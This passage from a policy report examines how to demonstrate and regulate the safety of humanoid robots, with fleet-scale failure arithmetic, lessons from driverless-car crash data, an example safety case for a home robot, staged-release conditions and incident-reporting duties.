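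The same report's chapter on the market is stricter, however, and concludes that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone uses them around the public or untrained people. The two positions are compatible if the experience comes from places where a falling robot cannot hit anyone. In a fenced warehouse, operators can learn how often a robot falls, on what kind of floor and after what kind of fault, without endangering customers or children.

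Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 now lets member states allow supervised tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions, provided they first adopt detailed rules that protect health and safety. A state could require everyone running a test to record hours, falls and near misses in the same format and share the records with the committees.

Without such records, the argument for field experience is weak. Thousands of humanoids have already performed in front of crowds, but nobody had to record how often they fell or how long they ran, so the committees have learned little beyond what viral videos showed. Waiting until 2028 would not produce those figures. Regulators could require them now, and keep legged robots out of falling distance of the public until a standard sets a limit and a test for it.

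## How much evidence is enough, and deciding on release

Before setting a limit on failures, a regulator has to work out how many failures a rate that looks tiny for one robot would produce across a whole fleet. One million humanoids running four hours a day would run for 1.46 billion hours a year. If each had a safety function that failed dangerously once per million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour), the worst rate that performance level d allows, the fleet would have 1,460 dangerous failures a year. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the best rate within that level, it would have 146.

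Automation World reports that the protective functions of Agility's Digit are rated at performance level d. The failure rate for that level applies to each function separately, so a robot with five such functions could have up to five times as many failures as a robot with one.

### From a dangerous failure to an injury

A dangerous failure means only that the protection would not work if someone needed it. Suppose the function stops the robot when a person steps into its path. To estimate injuries, an engineer also needs the chances that someone steps into the path before a self-test finds the fault, that this person cannot get out of the way, and that the contact causes a serious injury.

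If those chances are 20%, 50% and 10%, one failure in 100 ends in a serious injury. The fleet would then seriously injure about 15 people a year at 10⁻⁶ and one or two at 10⁻⁷. If the robots had no self-test and faults stayed hidden for weeks, the 20% would rise to nearly 100%, and serious injuries at 10⁻⁶ would rise to about 73 a year. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has published measured ones for humanoids.

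The estimate also covers only failures of protective functions. A robot can slip on a wet floor, hand over the wrong tablets or obey an intruder while every protective function works, and the estimate doesn't include the injuries that result.

### Why testing alone cannot clear a robot

By the rule of three, a maker needs about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The table shows how long this takes if each robot runs four hours a day.

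| Rate to demonstrate | Failures a year in a million robots | Failure-free hours needed | With 1,000 robots | With 82,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 1,460 | 3 million | 2 years | 9 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 146 | 30 million | 20 years | 3 months |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 15 | 300 million | 205 years | 2½ years |

A test fleet of 1,000 robots would produce the evidence too slowly. A fleet of 82,000, the high forecast for all shipments in 2026, would produce it quickly, but only after the public had begun to bear the risk. A single failure would raise the required hours from 30 million to about 47 million.

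Humanoid robots are accumulating operating hours much more slowly than shipment figures suggest. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate by LinkerBot founder Alex Zhou that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. If 2,000 robots of the same design worked four hours a day, they would need ten years to reach 30 million hours.

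Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if none failed dangerously in that time, this would show only that the dangerous failure rate is below about one in 22,000 hours. The robots also worked behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safely they behave around people.

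Software updates make the problem worse. If a maker with 82,000 robots changes their software every month, each version runs for only about 10 million hours across the fleet, a third of what the 10⁻⁷ target requires. The maker need not restart the count of hours after changing the colours on a screen, but it should after retraining the balance controller, at least for falls. It can preserve some of its evidence by keeping the protective functions on a separate controller and not changing that controller's software when it updates the AI.

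### Ways around the missing hours

A safety argument based on a robot's physical design needs the fewest hours of operating data. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) makes a wheeled humanoid called AIR, which has its motors and gearboxes in the torso and uses tendons to move its light arms. The company says the robot's safety "comes from how it is built, not from software holding it back". If a laboratory confirms that the arms cannot hit hard enough to injure someone, nobody needs millions of hours of operation to show that such injuries are rare. But a light arm can still spill boiling water, and the company's announcement doesn't include force measurements.

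Fault injection means causing faults on purpose and watching how the robot reacts. Suppose component data show that a fault needing a safe reaction occurs once in 10,000 hours. If the robot reacts safely to all but one in 1,000 of these faults, its dangerous failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating the one-in-1,000 figure takes 3,000 injected faults without an unsafe reaction. At ten minutes each, one robot could complete them in three weeks of continuous testing. The result holds only if the injected faults resemble the real mix, including faults in mid-step and with a load, and it covers only the kinds of faults that somebody thought to inject.

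Simulation can quickly supply millions of hours of testing, but the Safe-Stop system failed more often on a real Unitree G1 than it had in simulation. A maker should therefore count simulated hours as evidence only where a random sample of the simulated tests, repeated on real robots, gives the same results.

Near misses provide earlier warning than injuries because there are more of them. If a fleet has 100 near misses for every serious injury, a rise from 100 near misses to 200 is obvious, whereas a rise from one injury to two could easily be chance. However, the ratio may change. If a software update reduced light bumps but not heavy falls, the near-miss count would drop while the serious danger stayed the same.

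The remaining option is to release robots in stages, so that a mistake injures few people before anyone notices. The rule of three also shows how fast the stages can grow. If one stage passes without an injury and the next runs for twice as many hours, up to about 6 injuries in the second stage would be consistent with the first stage's record. If it runs for ten times as many hours, the number is about 30. 1X (2026), which makes a home humanoid called NEO, plans to raise its capacity from 10,000 robots a year to more than 100,000 by the end of 2027, so an injury-free first year would be weak reassurance about the second.

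### What driverless cars taught

Driverless cars faced the same problem and now have the operating hours that humanoids lack. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports on more than 220 million miles driven without a human through March 2026. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas (92% in its previous update), and 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The company estimates that its cars avoided 47 serious crashes, which implies they had about 3 where human drivers would have had 50.

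Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, that found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Insurance claims do not depend on the operator's crash reports, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

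Even this record provides little evidence about the rarest outcomes. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 5.4 million miles without a serious crash, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. Average human drivers would have had a 30% chance of matching that clean record. But less severe crashes are more common, so Waymo could already show a real reduction in those in Atlanta.

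Deaths are even rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate of fatal crashes at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. If Waymo had driven all 220 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three would only have shown that its rate was below 1.4.

A growing fleet can also injure more people even as each vehicle becomes safer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that driverless vehicles in the United States had 9.4 incidents with injury or damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. But mileage grew 3.3-fold, so total incidents almost doubled. Humanoid shipments are growing at a similar pace, so the public will probably see more accidents even if the robots improve.

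Comparing crash rates can also mislead when they count different things. Driverless operators must report bumps far too minor for the police, so their rate of 5.4 per million miles isn't directly comparable to American drivers' rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. By Jang's criteria, only about a quarter of 2,450 reported incidents would, or might, have reached the police if humans had been driving.

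Humanoid makers lack much of the data that made the comparison possible. Agility has announced a running total of hours for its own robots, but there is no industry-wide count of hours to compare with the number of accidents, and no established figure for how often people doing the same jobs hurt someone. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit thinks humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems that collect failures and learn from them. iMerit's business is data for AI, so it benefits from that view, but the lack of an industry-wide count of hours supports it.

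A humanoid's safety record in warehouses needs to be discounted before it counts as evidence about homes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* considers a similar problem, which is how far an insurer should trust an operator's old record when its cars move somewhere new. If an assessor decided that ten warehouse hours were worth one home hour, 30 million warehouse hours would count as 3 million home hours. They should count for nothing when assessing risks that never arise in warehouses, such as injuring a crawling baby.

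### As safe as what?

Few people would accept household robots that were only as safe per hour as cars, even though they accept the risks of driving every day. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the American rate of fatal crashes is roughly one per 2.4 to 3 million hours of driving. At that rate, a million humanoids running four hours a day would kill about 500 to 600 people a year.

Comparing a robot with a human worker is fairer when the robot takes over a job that already endangers others. Driving is the clearest case, because a driverless taxi replaces a human driver who sometimes crashes. But a person who folds laundry endangers almost nobody, so nearly all the danger from a laundry robot is new.

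Industrial robots are a better guide to the technical side of humanoid safety than to the social side. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1, a fast robot arm, had earned certification at performance level d for use without a fence. Such an arm has two advantages over a humanoid in a household: it can go still when its power is cut, and the people near it are workers whom an employer can train.

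People will probably judge a home humanoid by the standard they apply to a washing machine, which nobody expects to injure a child in ordinary use. This is the strictest of the four comparisons and the most suitable for a home. A disabled person who could live independently with a robot's help might reasonably accept more risk than someone who only wants help tidying, but visitors to that person's home have not agreed to the extra risk.

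People who choose to buy a humanoid robot also expose toddlers, care-home residents and passers-by to a risk they didn't choose. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, described the first NEO deliveries as an experimental process in which customers help the robots learn. A two-year-old in a customer's home would be part of that experiment without being able to agree to it.

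A regulator should limit the risk to the most exposed person as well as the fleet's total risk. Ten serious injuries a year among a million homes is an average risk of 1 in 100,000 per home. If all ten happened in the 100,000 homes with a toddler, the risk in those homes would be 1 in 10,000, ten times the average.

### A short safety case for a home humanoid

The robot in this example is imaginary but resembles NEO, which is 1.68 m tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. It would release about 250 joules if it fell over, as estimated with the rod model. It tidies, folds laundry and clears tables in a home without stairs, where every resident is an adult who has agreed to it and can move out of its way.

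The top claim is that the robot has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of seriously injuring someone in that home. To show this from experience alone, the maker would need 300,000 homes to use the robot for a year without a serious injury. The case therefore has to rest on narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It does not fall on anyone hard enough to injure them seriously | Fall counts from real homes, push and power-loss tests, impacts on dummies | No failure rate for the balance controller, and no standard stability test |
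| Its arm cannot injure an adult, even at full power | Laboratory force measurements with the software limits switched off | An object in its hand can do more harm than the arm |
| It carries nothing hot, sharp or heavy near people | Cooking disabled, trials with disguised and half-hidden objects | It may not recognise a full cup of hot tea |
| An AI error does not lead to serious harm | Trials in homes that outsiders choose, separate devices that limit the AI | The oddest situations are missing from the trials |
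| Nobody outside the home can move it without permission | Independent attacks, approval by the household for each remote session | One undiscovered flaw could expose every robot |
| An adult can always stop it safely | Injected faults, stop tests in mid-step and with a load | Cutting the power makes it fall |
| The maker would soon learn that a claim was wrong | Logged hours, compulsory reports, updates that reach a few homes first | Families may not report minor injuries |

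A laboratory could largely settle the claim about the arm in a few weeks. The claim about falls is much weaker. Ding and colleagues could assign failure rates to the light curtain and safety controller around their humanoid, but not to the robot's own stopping reaction. SMARTmania reports that NEO almost fell while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial, even though a person was steering it.

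The claim about AI errors is no stronger, because models in the RoboRisk and RoboHarm tests missed hazards and carried out harmful orders. An assessor should reject this safety case as it stands. It would be easier to defend if the robot worked only in unoccupied rooms and sat down when someone entered. The risk would then depend mostly on how reliably the robot detects people, which testers can measure.

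RPTU, a German university, has a project to develop reusable safety-case modules and a certification procedure for humanoids that work directly beside people. Shared modules could save manufacturers repeated work and make their safety arguments easier to compare. They could also spread mistakes, because an assessor who has accepted a module many times may stop checking whether it fits each new robot.

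### Stages of release

Agility Robotics describes expanding from factories and warehouses to restricted areas with trained staff, such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, and only then to service counters, grocery stores and homes. The company says it will need more evidence at each step. The table below turns a similar sequence into conditions that an outsider could check. The numbers are illustrative.

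| Stage | Condition for entry | Condition for stopping | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced cell | The robot cannot reach or fall past the fence; 3,000 injected faults without a dangerous reaction | Any part of the robot crosses the fence, or a stop fails | Accredited laboratory that inspects the site |
| Trained workers, no fence | 300,000 hours in cells without missing a person or test dummy; person detection at performance level d | A serious injury, or twice the predicted number of near misses | Laboratory and workplace-safety authority |
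| Shops and care-home corridors, with an attendant | 3 million hours among trained workers without a serious injury; force tests at a child's height | An injury that needs medical treatment, or any blow to a child's head | Certification body and accident insurer |
| Homes where all residents are consenting adults | 3 million hours in public places without a serious injury; an accepted safety case for homes | A serious injury, or a takeover by an outsider | Certification body that a regulator assigns |
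| Homes with children or people who cannot get away | 30 million hours in adults' homes without a serious injury; force limits based on data about children and frail people | A serious injury to anyone who did not choose the risk | Public authority, with specialists in child injuries and care |

Agility's 65,000 hours would not meet the condition for leaving the cell, but a larger warehouse fleet could meet it quickly. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would log 300,000 hours in 15 days and 3 million in five months. The 30 million hours in adults' homes would take 20,000 robots about a year at four hours a day. Those hours would show a serious-injury rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 1 in 7,000 per home per year. That bound is still 15 times the limit in the safety case, so the laboratory evidence would have to cover the difference.

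Stop conditions have to be fixed before a stage begins, since a maker with thousands of paying customers will be tempted to explain an injury away. Memmesheimer and colleagues set the pass and fail criteria for their service robots in advance. When a stop condition is met, deliveries should pause and robots of that model should go back one stage until investigators find the cause. This should not automatically lead to a permanent ban, because even if the robot met the 1 in 100,000 limit, 20,000 homes would have about an 18% chance of at least one serious injury in a year.

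The assessor must also have no stake in the result. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited NVIDIA's inspection laboratory to evaluate AI robots. But NVIDIA also supplies the safety computer for Agility's newest Digit, so someone else should assess that robot. An insurer has a better incentive because it pays when an assessment is wrong. Agility's co-founder Hurst told Stacker that insurers need a way to understand the risk they underwrite, and the company is building a certification scheme for them.

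### What operators should have to report

Staged release works only if operators report what goes wrong. In the United States, a federal order requires companies that operate automated cars to report crashes, including minor ones. Operators of humanoid robots have no equivalent duty, although general workplace and consumer laws require them to report some serious injuries and defects.

A reporting duty for humanoids should include hours of operation near people, broken down by model, software version and type of place. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) had mileage data for only 48 months of a much longer series of driverless-car incidents, so it could not calculate an incident rate for the rest. Humanoid operators could avoid this gap by uploading hours automatically from the first delivery.

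Companies also need common definitions. Jang found that Waymo recorded its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded its own as having a remote operator. A search of the files for "no operator" therefore returned almost only Waymo's crashes. Humanoid makers could create the same confusion unless they record in every report whether someone was steering the robot or only watching it.

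Measures of severity that seem objective can also mislead. Operators tow away driverless cars that cannot restart themselves, even after slight damage, so counting tows exaggerates how severe the crashes were. If a humanoid sits down as a precaution, that could similarly be counted as a failure. The regulator should count protective stops separately, or manufacturers will have a reason to make their robots stop less often.

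Written accounts also need checking. In at least 7.5% of the driverless crashes with a recorded injury, the operator did not mention the injury in its narrative. This is another reason to require the raw log and video, and to let injured people file reports themselves.

### What makers do now

Before its newest model, Agility Robotics deployed every Digit robot behind barriers. One passed a field evaluation by a recognised testing laboratory at a customer's site, but the company's *Beyond the Hype* acknowledges that such evaluations apply only to the site where they are done.

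In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without a fence. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, a separate safety controller makes the robot move around a person, stop or sit down if someone gets too close. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall. Under the rod model, its fall would release about 1,150 joules, five times as much as a G1's fall, so it is very important that the robot sits down in time.

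Agility plans to offer early access to its robot in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year, probably before ISO publishes its standard for such robots. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* quotes the company's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, in Italian as saying "we are building" the robot's safety file. Hurst thinks humanoids in households are more than ten years away.

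1X is putting robots in homes much sooner. Robots from its factory go first to the company's laboratory and internal home testing, and 1X planned the first customer deliveries for 2026. SMARTmania reports that the early robots will do only basic chores on their own, with a remote employee guiding the rest. 1X blocks cooking at first, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter. These limits are sensible, but no public record shows how many hours of internal testing 1X considers enough, or what result would delay deliveries.

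In September 2026, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified AgiBot's A3 Ultra humanoid for electrical, mechanical and functional safety, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026). This seems to be the closest thing to a 2026 certification of a humanoid for work beside people. A year earlier, TÜV Rheinland certified Mornine, a humanoid from the Chinese company AiMOGA, for machinery safety, radio equipment and cybersecurity, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *World's First* (2025). Neither announcement presents the certificates as approval for work among untrained people without a fence. A buyer should ask for the full certificate, which should state the intended use and the standards behind the tests.

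Another testing company, SGS-TÜV Saar, says that some tests of humanoids have shown forces above the human pain threshold. It sells safety assessments, so it gains from such warnings.

### Faster release or delay

Delaying release can also harm people. Wei Ding, the chief executive of Noble Machines, told The Wall Street Journal in an article republished by Mint that working close to toxic chemicals or heavy machinery is very dangerous for people. The company is building a humanoid to do such work instead. If a robot keeps a worker out of a poisonous tank, every year of delay leaves someone exposed. The same argument applies to driverless cars, since Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious crash every eight days.

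Care is the other pressing case. Rachman and colleagues imagine a crowded care home in 2036 where humanoids carry laundry and restock cupboards so that exhausted staff have time to talk to the residents. Neglect in an understaffed home also injures people, but an accident involving a robot would attract far more attention.

The case for delay is that little is known about the rate of serious harm, and that many of those harmed may never have agreed to the risk. A fault can reach 100,000 homes and injure many people before anyone notices it. Makers could lose too, because a few children's deaths might turn the public against useful robots as well as dangerous ones. Agility argues that the larger markets will go to the companies that build the safety foundation, not to those moving fastest today. This argument favors Agility, which is starting in factories, but its rivals have an equally obvious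 interest in speed.

The benefits and dangers of a humanoid depend on where it is used, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. In a sealed chemical plant, it may spare workers from harm and there is nobody for it to fall on, so it can be released quickly with little more than a fence and a reliable way to stop it. In a living room, the benefit is mostly convenience and the people at risk include children, so delaying release does little harm.

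The decision is hard for care homes because they badly need the help, but their residents are the least able to step away from a falling robot. Wheeled robots could first take over work in the laundry, kitchens and storerooms, where only trained staff would meet them. That would free some of the staff's time without making frail residents rely on a humanoid whose chance of falling nobody has measured.
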